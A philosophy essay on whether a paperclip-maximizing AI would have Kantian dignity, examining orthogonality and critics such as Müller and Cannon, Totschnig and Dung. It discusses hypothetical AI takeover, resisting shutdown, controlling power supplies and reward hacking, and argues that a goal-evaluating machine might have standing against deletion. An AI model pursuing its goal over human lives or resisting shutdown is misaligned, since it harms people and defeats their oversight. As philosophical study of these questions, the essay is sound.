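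For Humean constructivists, being a valuer would not give the maximizer dignity, because no status exists that all agents must respect whatever they value. Human beings don't have such a status either. The residents would still have excellent reasons to stop the machine, because they value their lives and one another. But as on Hume's account, they could not call its goal a mistake.

### Enoch's shmagent

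David Enoch allows that agency may require a being to value certain things, but asks why anyone should care about being an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks whatever agency requires. If a Kantian tells the shmagent that it isn't really acting, it can answer that it is content to do something else. Similarly, someone who moves chess pieces without trying to win may not be playing chess, but they still need a reason to start playing it.

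Kantians reply that nobody can quit agency the way one can quit a chess game, because deciding whether to be an agent is itself an exercise of agency. Enoch answers that even someone who can't quit a game may play it half-heartedly and see no reason to care about its aim.

The maximizer might be a shmagent. It builds factories and outwits its opponents, but its only reason to ask whether it should become an agent would be to find out how this would affect production. If it is a shmagent, Enoch's objection doesn't threaten the claim that it lacks dignity, since Kantians already suspect that it is not an agent in their sense. The objection is more troubling for the residents, who may be unable to act without valuing humanity. If Enoch is right, this doesn't show that humanity deserves to be valued.

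Korsgaard thinks that people can see value only from the standpoint of someone making a choice. She compares value with colour. A surgeon who opened a man's skull could find out why the man sees red, but would not find the red he sees. Stern defends her on this point, provided she claims only that people must find themselves valuable, not that they are valuable from the point of view of the universe. This gives the residents a basis for respecting one another, but no argument to offer a machine that has never occupied the standpoint of choice.

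### Gewirth's lower bar

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from a simpler idea of action. He required only that an agent act voluntarily and for a purpose. The agent must see some good in the purpose, but as Kahn notes, it need not be objectively good. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. I act voluntarily for a purpose that seems good to me.
2. I need freedom and a basic level of well-being to act for any purpose.
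3. I must therefore hold that other people ought not to take these from me, and so claim a right to them.
4. I claim this right because I am an agent with purposes.
5. I must therefore accept that every such agent has the same right.

The maximizer clearly has a purpose in a loose sense. Gewirth also requires that the purpose seem good to the agent, but this requirement is weak, since the agent only has to favour the purpose. It is less clear whether the machine acts voluntarily. Gewirth requires agents to control their behaviour through informed, unforced choices. The maximizer is very well informed, and nobody coerces it while it plans. But Gewirth also excludes behaviour that results from internal causes beyond the agent's control, such as reflexes and disease, and a Kantian could say that a programmed goal is another such cause.

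The maximizer could also stop at the third step. It wants people to stay away from its power supply and will keep them away, but it doesn't need to believe that they ought to stay away. A lock keeps people out of a house without claiming a right to privacy. If the maximizer did claim a right, Gewirth's argument would commit it to granting the residents the same right, and it would contradict itself by clearing the town.

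The residents do claim rights, and if their only ground is that they act voluntarily for purposes, they must grant rights to any machine that does the same. They could instead base their rights on the ability to make and answer claims, but Gewirth's argument would then require more than voluntary action for a purpose. Of the constructivist arguments, his gives the maximizer the best chance of having rights. Those rights would not cover an attack on the town, because the residents would have them too.

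### Animals and a different way of being an end in itself

Kant thought that people have no duties to animals. In his view, cruelty to a dog is wrong because it weakens a disposition that is useful to morality, and the duty to avoid it is one that people owe to themselves. Korsgaard agrees that animals are not rational, but she denies that they are mere things.

She argues that people value much more than their rationality when they value themselves. A woman who takes an aspirin for a headache treats the end of her pain as worth bringing about, and pain is bad for her as an animal, not just as a reasoner. Kahn distinguishes two versions of the argument. In the weaker one, consistency requires the woman to care about the same interests wherever they occur, including in a hen on a factory farm. In the stronger one, she has also treated the self that can suffer as an end in itself, so she must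 treat every animal with such a self as an end too.

In her 2021 paper, Korsgaard explains that people can be ends in themselves in two senses. In the first, a person's choices can make claims on other rational beings, as a citizen's vote does. In the second, what is good or bad for a being can matter absolutely. Only rational beings can claim that their good matters, because only they can ask whether their ends are worth pursuing. But she sees no reason why the claim should cover only rational beings. Voters can similarly pass laws to protect children who cannot vote.

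A critic can answer that people value their animal nature only as the nature of a rational being. Korsgaard asks such a critic to imagine he is about to permanently lose his reason, and can decide beforehand whether anyone will torture him afterwards. She thinks nobody could honestly say the torture wouldn't matter. Kahn disagrees. When he asks students whether they should fear torture after somebody has erased their memories, only a few say yes, and he infers that people could be sincerely indifferent to torture after losing their reason. This evidence is weak, because the students may think the victim would be someone else and still think that person's pain matters.

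Kahn's more serious objection comes from the original regress argument. If rational choice is the condition of all other value, then the interests of animals matter only because rational beings value them. Korsgaard can reply that when rational beings value their own freedom from pain, they declare that pain matters in anyone who can feel it. But then the reason for protecting animals depends on what valuing themselves commits people to, and Kahn doubts that it commits them to so much. He does not conclude that Kantians must neglect animals, since others have defended duties concerning them in more traditional ways.

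Korsgaard also denies that rationality makes people superior to other animals. John Stuart Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a pig satisfied, and Korsgaard asks for whom it would be better. Pigs love rooting in straw and would get nothing from poetry. By the same reasoning, the maximizer's inability to evaluate its ends is a misfortune for it only if things can go well or badly for it and the inability affects how they go.

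Whether things can go well or badly for the maximizer depends on more than whether it has a goal. In the 2004 lecture, Korsgaard adopts Aristotle's idea that a living thing is matter arranged to maintain and reproduce that arrangement, whereas a car is matter arranged to carry people. The maximizer maintains itself, but only to make paperclips. Animals also perceive the world and guide their own movements, and Korsgaard is concerned with those that can feel. If the maximizer feels nothing, failing to make paperclips need not be bad for it, just as running out of petrol is not bad for a car.

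On Korsgaard's view, if engineers built a maximizer that could suffer, people would have to treat it as an end in itself in the sense that applies to animals. They would need a good reason to shut it down painfully if they could do so painlessly. It would still have no standing to make its choice of site B a reason for the residents, just as a fox has no standing to make its choice of a henhouse a reason for the farmer.

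## Orthogonality: which version the Kantian reply accepts and which it denies

The Kantian reply concerns a machine that is very good at finding means but cannot judge its own goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that such a machine is possible, so a Kantian might welcome the thesis. But people also use "orthogonality" to mean that no final goal is more rational than any other, which a Kantian cannot accept. Whether the reply presupposes that orthogonality is false depends on which meaning we use.

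### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent with more or less any final goal could have more or less any level of intelligence. He says "more or less" because a few combinations are doubtful. A very simple system might not have room for a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be less intelligent might not stay intelligent for long if it could rewrite itself. The thesis is about logical possibility, so it could be true even if engineers found it very hard to give a superintelligence the goal they intended.

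Bostrom writes of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers mean more by it. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pains normally, except for those that fall on a Tuesday, to which he is indifferent. Parfit thought it irrational that this man would rather face agony on a Tuesday than the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Bostrom takes no position on this, because the man could still be very good at planning, for instance by scheduling painful dental work for Tuesdays.

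Bostrom makes the same allowance for morality. The orthogonality thesis could be true even if there are objective moral facts that every fully rational agent would understand, and that nobody could fully understand without being motivated to act on them. An agent might still reason perfectly about means while lacking some other faculty that full rationality requires. A Kantian would call that faculty pure practical reason.

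### Three claims with one name

Three claims often go by the name of orthogonality:

- The capability claim: skill at finding means is compatible with any final goal.
- The motivation claim: a being that can evaluate its ends could still pursue any goal.
- The justification claim: no final goal is more rational than any other.

The capability claim does not imply the justification claim. A locksmith's skill is equally useful to householders and burglars, but that doesn't make burglary as reasonable as fitting locks.

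Bostrom's thesis is the capability claim, but it is easily confused with the justification claim, on which he took no position. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, explain his thesis by saying that the goals of the agents it covers may differ enormously and that "any goal is as good as any other," which is the justification claim.

### The capability claim

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the capability claim, that highly intelligent agents with more or less any final goal can exist. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for the agent to use. He thinks "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence" because he is only asking whether a system can achieve its goals in many situations, whatever goes on inside it.

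This makes the claim easier for a Kantian to accept. If Korsgaard is right that instrumental reason cannot exist alone, the maximizer may be only a mechanism that imitates a reasoner, but it could still be extremely efficient.

One of Armstrong's arguments is about an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose engineers connect an oracle to a less intelligent planner whose goal is to make paperclips. The planner queries the oracle about what would happen if it built on site A or site B, and chooses the site that would yield more paperclips. The planner and the oracle together are a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. Anyone who thinks no superintelligence could have this goal must therefore also think nobody could build an oracle.

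The Kantian reply fits the capability claim well. If a merely instrumental optimizer were impossible, the statement that such a machine has no dignity would still be true, but it would not apply to any machine.

However, Armstrong's argument does not show that every part of an efficient system would be merely instrumental. To predict how people will respond to moral arguments, the oracle might need to understand those arguments very well, and perhaps it could also evaluate ends. If it could, engineers who forced it to serve the planner would be treating a being with rational nature merely as a means, as they would if they kidnapped a scientist and made her answer questions. The combined system would still make paperclips. Armstrong does not discuss dignity, but his example suggests that we can't tell from a system's efficiency and goal whether any part of it has dignity.

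Armstrong also imagines a program in which one part threatens to erase the rest unless it works towards a certain goal. Suppose the goal is making paperclips and the threatened part can set ends. It would then be like Kant's prisoner, who digs a trench to avoid a beating: it would work hard at making paperclips, but its own end would be to survive. Armstrong expects that if it were anything like a human being, it would quickly make the goal its own, as hostages sometimes take up their captors' cause. A Kantian would say that nobody could force it to adopt the goal, but she could agree that it might do so, and that a being that can evaluate ends would then be devoted to paperclips.

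### Kant on evil and the motivation claim

Kant thought that someone could be able to recognize the moral law and still behave badly. Merritt explains in *Kant on Evil* that, for Kant, human beings have two basic incentives, self-love and morality. An evil person puts them in the wrong order, doing what morality requires only on condition that it suits his self-love (6:36). A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because honesty is good for business has made this mistake, even if he never cheats anyone.

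Kant thought the whole human species shared this kind of evil. According to Merritt, he held that people corrupt themselves as soon as they begin to use their reason, and that they are nevertheless to blame for it. *Kant's Idealized Imputation of the Propensity to Evil in Religion* (2025) notes the common criticism that an innate propensity to evil seems incompatible with freedom. Merritt replies that people inevitably bring the propensity on themselves at some point in their development, but that this is not strictly necessary, since they can and should overcome it.

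A free being could rank paperclips above the moral law, as Kant's evil person ranks self-love above it. It would respect the rights of the town's residents as long as doing so lost it no paperclips, and it would clear the town for an expected gain of 240,000 paperclips. The strangeness of the goal makes little difference, because Kant held in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:22) that every principle based on an object of desire belongs under self-love. He could therefore accept much of the motivation claim. In his arithmetic of good and evil, this being's conduct would have the value −*a*, while the conduct of a being that reasons only instrumentally has the value 0.

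Kant would not accept the motivation claim without exceptions. As Merritt notes, he denied that a human being could be "diabolically" evil, that is, do evil for its own sake (6:35). On this view, nobody could adopt the final goal of breaking the moral law just because it is the law. He also thought the law remains an incentive even for the worst people. Unlike the ordinary maximizer, a free paperclip maximizer would therefore have some motive to spare the residents, but would choose to put paperclips first.

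Kantians would also explain the free maximizer's behaviour differently from Bostrom. He suggests that an agent, however intelligent, could be motivated to do anything if it had strong enough standing desires. For Kant, a desire of any strength can make a free being act only if that being adopts a rule of acting on it. Bostrom and Kant could both predict that the town will be destroyed, but Kant would hold the free maximizer responsible.

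### The justification claim

Only the justification claim, that no final goal is more rational than any other, conflicts with the Kantian reply. If it were true, people could evaluate ends with great care, but there would be no right answer for them to find. It would be strange to base dignity on the capacity for that kind of evaluation.

The definition of dignity creates a more direct conflict. Saying that the residents have dignity means that reason forbids any agent to treat them merely as means, whatever its goals. If turning people into wire were as rational a goal as any other, reason would not forbid it, and nobody would have dignity in Kant's sense.

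The Kantian reply claims that human beings have dignity and that the maximizer doesn't. Only the first claim conflicts with the justification claim, which implies that nobody has dignity. Someone can therefore deny the maximizer dignity without rejecting any of the three forms of orthogonality, but anyone who also says that human beings have dignity must reject the justification claim. Bostrom does not discuss dignity, but this conclusion follows from Kant's definition of it.

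A Kantian only has to show that some final goals fail a test of rationality that applies to everyone, not that music is a more rational goal than stamp collecting.

Reath's procedural standards seem at first to provide such a test, because they give people something to get right when they evaluate their ends. That may be enough for a Kantian who bases dignity on the capacity to evaluate.

But Reath's standards cannot explain why other people must respect that capacity. Although they can help someone choose between learning the piano and learning Italian, a Kantian needs the moral law to explain why nobody may use that person as raw material. Reath himself relies on morality to rule out a criminal's ends. Without a moral standard, a gang that planned to rob the residents might pass the same test as the residents.

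Allison and Bader make the capacity for morality part of what gives a being dignity. Korsgaard and Wood could base dignity on a broader capacity, but they would still need a moral standard to say what people owe to any being with that capacity.

### Whether a capable machine would question its goal

Some critics of orthogonality doubt that a machine could be as capable as the maximizer and still be unable to question its goal. Müller and Cannon start from a common argument that AI threatens human survival:

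1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI poses a risk to the existence of humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine that escapes human control must have general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. The premise about goals is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal but doesn't reflect on the goal itself. With the word used in two senses, the conclusion does not follow.

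Müller and Cannon illustrate this with chess. An ordinary chess program considers only moves on the board, so it is not dangerous. To become dangerous, it would have to consider the wider world and realize, for example, that it would win more often if it controlled the electricity supply. But people who consider the wider world can also question the point of the game. An adult playing against a small child may decide that it matters more that they both enjoy the game, and let the child win.

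Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved program for the board game Go. It can work out that it will not win if someone turns it off, and that it could pay its opponent to lose. Yet it supposedly cannot think that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". They think this limit is arbitrary.

A defender of orthogonality can reply that the program's goal determines the limit. The program searches for facts that affect its chances of winning, such as the electricity supply. The fact that some things matter more than winning affects those chances only when it helps to predict what an opponent will do. Armstrong's planner could likewise get excellent forecasts from an oracle and never query it about whether paperclips are worth making. Müller and Cannon may still be right that the two abilities tend to develop together, as they seem to in people, but this would not rule out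 a machine with only one of them.

Totschnig (2020) similarly argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* that an AI with a general understanding of the world could be fully autonomous. He reserves the term "full autonomy" for the ability to decide on one's own goal or principle of action, which Kant described as giving oneself the law. A self-driving car lacks this ability because its goal is fixed.

Totschnig calls reasoning like Bostrom's the "finality argument". The argument is that a rational agent keeps its final goal because changing it would not serve that goal. Its defenders attribute people's changes of goal to the messiness of the human mind. Totschnig replies that the argument wrongly treats an agent's goals as separate from its understanding of the world.

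An agent has to interpret its goal. In an example Totschnig takes from the philosopher Steve Petersen, a maximizer that has used up all the paper, and all the people who might clip it, has to decide whether another piece of bent wire would still be a paperclip. If it decides not, it will stop before it uses up the universe. A more technical description of the goal might not prevent this, because technical terms depend on scientific theories, which may turn out to be false. Nobody today would know how to carry out an order to collect phlogiston, for example, a substance chemists once believed burning things gave off.

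This could make a real machine much harder to predict, and Totschnig thinks that for all practical purposes it already amounts to full autonomy. But a machine that works out what "paperclip" means is not yet judging whether paperclips are worth making. Like the machine whose goal is written on a card in a sealed envelope, it can learn what its goal is but cannot question it.

Totschnig's argument about validity matters more for dignity. He thinks a general intelligence would understand that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it. It would therefore adopt a goal only if the goal seemed valid in light of the values it recognized, which means it would be evaluating its ends.

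The argument's weak point is the step from understanding what goals are to requiring a justification for one's own. The maximizer could know that people expect goals to be justified, and use this to predict their arguments, without treating its own goal's lack of justification as a reason to stop pursuing it. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to Totschnig from a computer scientist's perspective, distinguishes the fixed measurable quantity that often counts as a goal in AI systems from a more abstract notion of goals. Totschnig may be right that a goal in the abstract sense needs a value behind it, but a measurable quantity can determine what a machine does without one.

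### Dung's defence of orthogonality

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung defends orthogonality but grants that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at moral reasoning and might write excellent ethics papers. He also thinks it would probably be able to reconsider its goal. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it will normally have no motive to change that goal, because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips. He reads the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what a system wants, which makes it compatible with any amount of moral knowledge.

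An obvious objection is that human beings do revise their final goals. Dung first replies that we could think of human final goals as basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise either. But a hunger striker who can't choose to stop being hungry can still decide not to make eating her end, and she may keep to that decision until she dies. A Kantian would say that Dung's comparison leaves out this decision.

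Dung's other reply is that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI systems but not in people. Engineers commonly train AI systems with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to get as high a score as possible on a measure someone else has chosen. A system can become very good at this even when the score is a poor measure of what the engineers wanted. For example, some systems that play video games have learned to move in circles and collect points indefinitely instead of playing as intended. Dung admits it is an open question whether engineers could produce the wide abilities of a superintelligence with any measure they liked.

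This second reply suits the Kantian because it leaves room for a difference between people, whose reasoning may affect what they ultimately pursue, and machines, whose reasoning does not. But Dung's concession about the ability to reconsider goals creates a problem for her. If the machine can judge its goal by an independent standard but has no motive to do so, it resembles the human paperclip fanatic, who has an ability he never uses, and it is not an instrumental optimizer. Dung does not discuss dignity, but the more abilities he grants the superintelligence, the harder it is for a Kantian to deny it dignity.

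Dung also considers an objection from Olle Häggström, who argues that a superintelligence must be moral if there are objective moral truths, if it is possible to know them, and if anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. The last view is called moral internalism. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism.

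Dung answers that internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgment, so we cannot use it to predict how a machine will behave. If a superintelligence announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips without hesitation, an internalist will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says is "not comforting."

Whether internalism is true would still affect the machine's status. If it is true, a machine that moral conclusions never motivate has never judged its goal wrong. It only produces sentences that would express this judgment if a person said them, and the Kantian reply applies to it. If internalism is false, the machine might sincerely judge its goal wrong and have no motive to change it. It could then evaluate ends but not act morally, and whether it had dignity would depend on which of these capacities dignity requires.

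| Machine | Does it have dignity if dignity requires evaluating ends? | Does it if dignity requires the capacity for morality? |
|---|---|---|
| An instrumental optimizer | No | No |
| A machine that judges its goal wrong but cannot be moved by the judgment | Yes | No |
| A machine that chooses its own goal, as Totschnig describes | Yes | Yes, if its reason can supply a moral motive |
| A free machine that puts paperclips before duty | Yes | Yes |

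### Dignity and duties for a machine that can judge its goal

Müller and Cannon argue, as does Totschnig, that any machine capable enough to take over the world could also judge its goal. If they are right, such a machine would have dignity, provided dignity requires only the capacity to evaluate ends. If dignity requires the capacity for morality, the machine would also have to be able to act on its moral judgments. Neither paper draws this conclusion, since Müller and Cannon are writing about the risks of AI and Totschnig about whether people could control it. But a Kantian who accepted their arguments couldn't use the reply against the machine in Bostrom's story, because that machine would have rational nature.

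The residents would then have duties to the machine. They could defend themselves against it, as they could against a human attacker, but they could not delete it just because guarding it was expensive. Suppose they promised it two million paperclips for entering a building where they planned to trap it. This looks like Kant's example of the lying promise, since the machine could not agree to what they were really doing. They might argue that an attacker has no right to complain about such a trick, but they would have to justify the trick as they would one played on a person.

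The machine would have duties as well. It would be forbidden to use the residents merely as means, so clearing the town would be a crime. The residents could demand its reasons and blame it for what it did, which would make no sense with a flood. It would also have a duty to itself not to sell its capacity to choose to the recycling company for one extra paperclip, because that would treat something with dignity as if it had a price.

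Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, object to the common idea that an autonomous machine is one that sets its own agenda, free of ethical constraints. They draw on a philosophical tradition in which ethics is an internal constraint on autonomy. Kant would agree that the moral law binds any autonomous machine. He wrote in the preface to his book on religion that a free being, precisely because it is free, binds itself through its reason to unconditional laws. But his account of evil does not guarantee that such a being will obey them.

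Totschnig asks whether a fully autonomous machine would give itself a law that includes respect for human beings. On Kant's view, the moral law would require this respect, but the machine could still freely put paperclips first. Totschnig concludes that the fear of a paperclip AI is unfounded. A Kantian has less reason to be confident, because she can say only that a fully autonomous AI would be guilty of wrongdoing if it put paperclips first.

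### The Humean rejoinder

A Humean can reject the whole contrast between beings that judge their ends and beings that don't:

1. Reason only finds means to ends that come from somewhere else.
2. So neither human beings nor the maximizer can judge their final ends by reason.
3. If dignity requires this ability, neither of them has dignity.
4. If dignity does not require it, the maximizer's lack of it is no reason to deny the maximizer dignity.

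As far as rational nature is concerned, human beings and the maximizer would then stand or fall together.

Müller and Cannon discuss a similar view, which they call relativism, as a possible way to save orthogonality. On this view, an agent could choose between two utility functions only by relying on a further goal that made one of them better. People who believe they are reflecting on their goals would be mistaken. Müller and Cannon complain that those who warn about the risks of AI have neither stated nor defended this assumption. Elsewhere, they point out that humans do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

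This fact will not persuade a Humean, who will say that one of a person's concerns was simply stronger than another. To refute this, a Kantian would have to show that reason can motivate people without relying on a desire.

Kant tried to do this with an example in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:30). A prince orders a man to give false evidence against an honourable person, and threatens to hang him if he refuses. The man may not be sure he would refuse, but Kant thought he must admit that he could. He knows he can refuse because he knows he ought to. Since the man would lose his life, Kant did not think desire could explain his ability to refuse.

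A Humean can point to other desires, such as sympathy for the victim or dread of living with the shame. She can also say that the man is wrong about what he could do. Kant's example shows how people think about their choices when they take morality seriously, but it doesn't prove that they are right.

But the Humean cannot get her first premise from Bostrom's thesis, because her premise is about all agents and the capability claim is only that some possible agents reason solely about means. Parrots can repeat words without understanding them, but it doesn't follow that all speakers do. If the maximizer is possible, then so is merely instrumental intelligence, but whether human beings have only that kind remains open.

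The Humean also doesn't have to treat human beings and the maximizer alike in every way. She may want to protect the residents because they can suffer, or because she cares about them, and have no concern for a machine that isn't conscious. As with Street's view, these reasons depend on what she happens to value, so they would give her no argument against someone who valued only paperclips.

### Whether the reply is neutral between value systems

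The residents had hoped to protest against the maximizer without claiming that human values are better than paperclips. The Kantian reply seems to allow this, because it appeals to a capacity and not to the worth of anyone's goals. Müller and Cannon nearly ask whether the reply succeeds when they discuss relativism, but they focus on risk and do not discuss dignity.

We can test the reply's neutrality by changing only the machine's goal. An optimizer with the fixed goal of human happiness might build hospitals and parks, but it cannot ask whether happiness is worth pursuing, just as the maximizer cannot ask this about paperclips. A Kantian must therefore say that it has no dignity either, even though the human fanatic who would clear a town for paperclips does. Giving dignity to the happiness optimizer but not the paperclip maximizer would mean ranking their goals, which the reply does not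 do.

The reply is only partly neutral. It requires the justification claim to be false, which agrees with Kant against Hume. It also implies that any system of values that permits treating people merely as means is wrong. Similarly, a judge hearing two farmers' dispute over a field need not decide whether wheat is better than cattle, but she does take a position on whether one farmer may burn down the other's barn.

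A critic could say that the bias lies deeper, in the choice of which capacity matters. Human beings can evaluate their ends, and human philosophers have concluded that this capacity gives a being dignity. By the maximizer's standard, the same capacity is useless or even dangerous, since it might lead a machine to stop making paperclips. Programmers writing a theory of dignity to suit the maximizer might base it on how many paperclips a being makes.

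A Kantian can answer that a critic who asks whether a standard is fair is already evaluating it, and so relies on the capacity whose importance he questions. The maximizer cannot complain for itself that the standard is unfair, because it doesn't claim that its goal deserves anything. But this answer shows only that the critic needs the capacity. Someone who complains in English that people overrate English may still be right. To show that the capacity gives a being dignity, the Kantian needs a further argument, such as Korsgaard's about what people commit themselves to when they choose.

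If an argument of that kind succeeds, the moral law binds every rational being, and the residents can appeal to it without favouring their own values. But if the justification claim is true, the residents have no more rational support for respecting beings that evaluate their ends than the maximizer has for making paperclips. They would be favouring their own kind, although that kind could include some machines.
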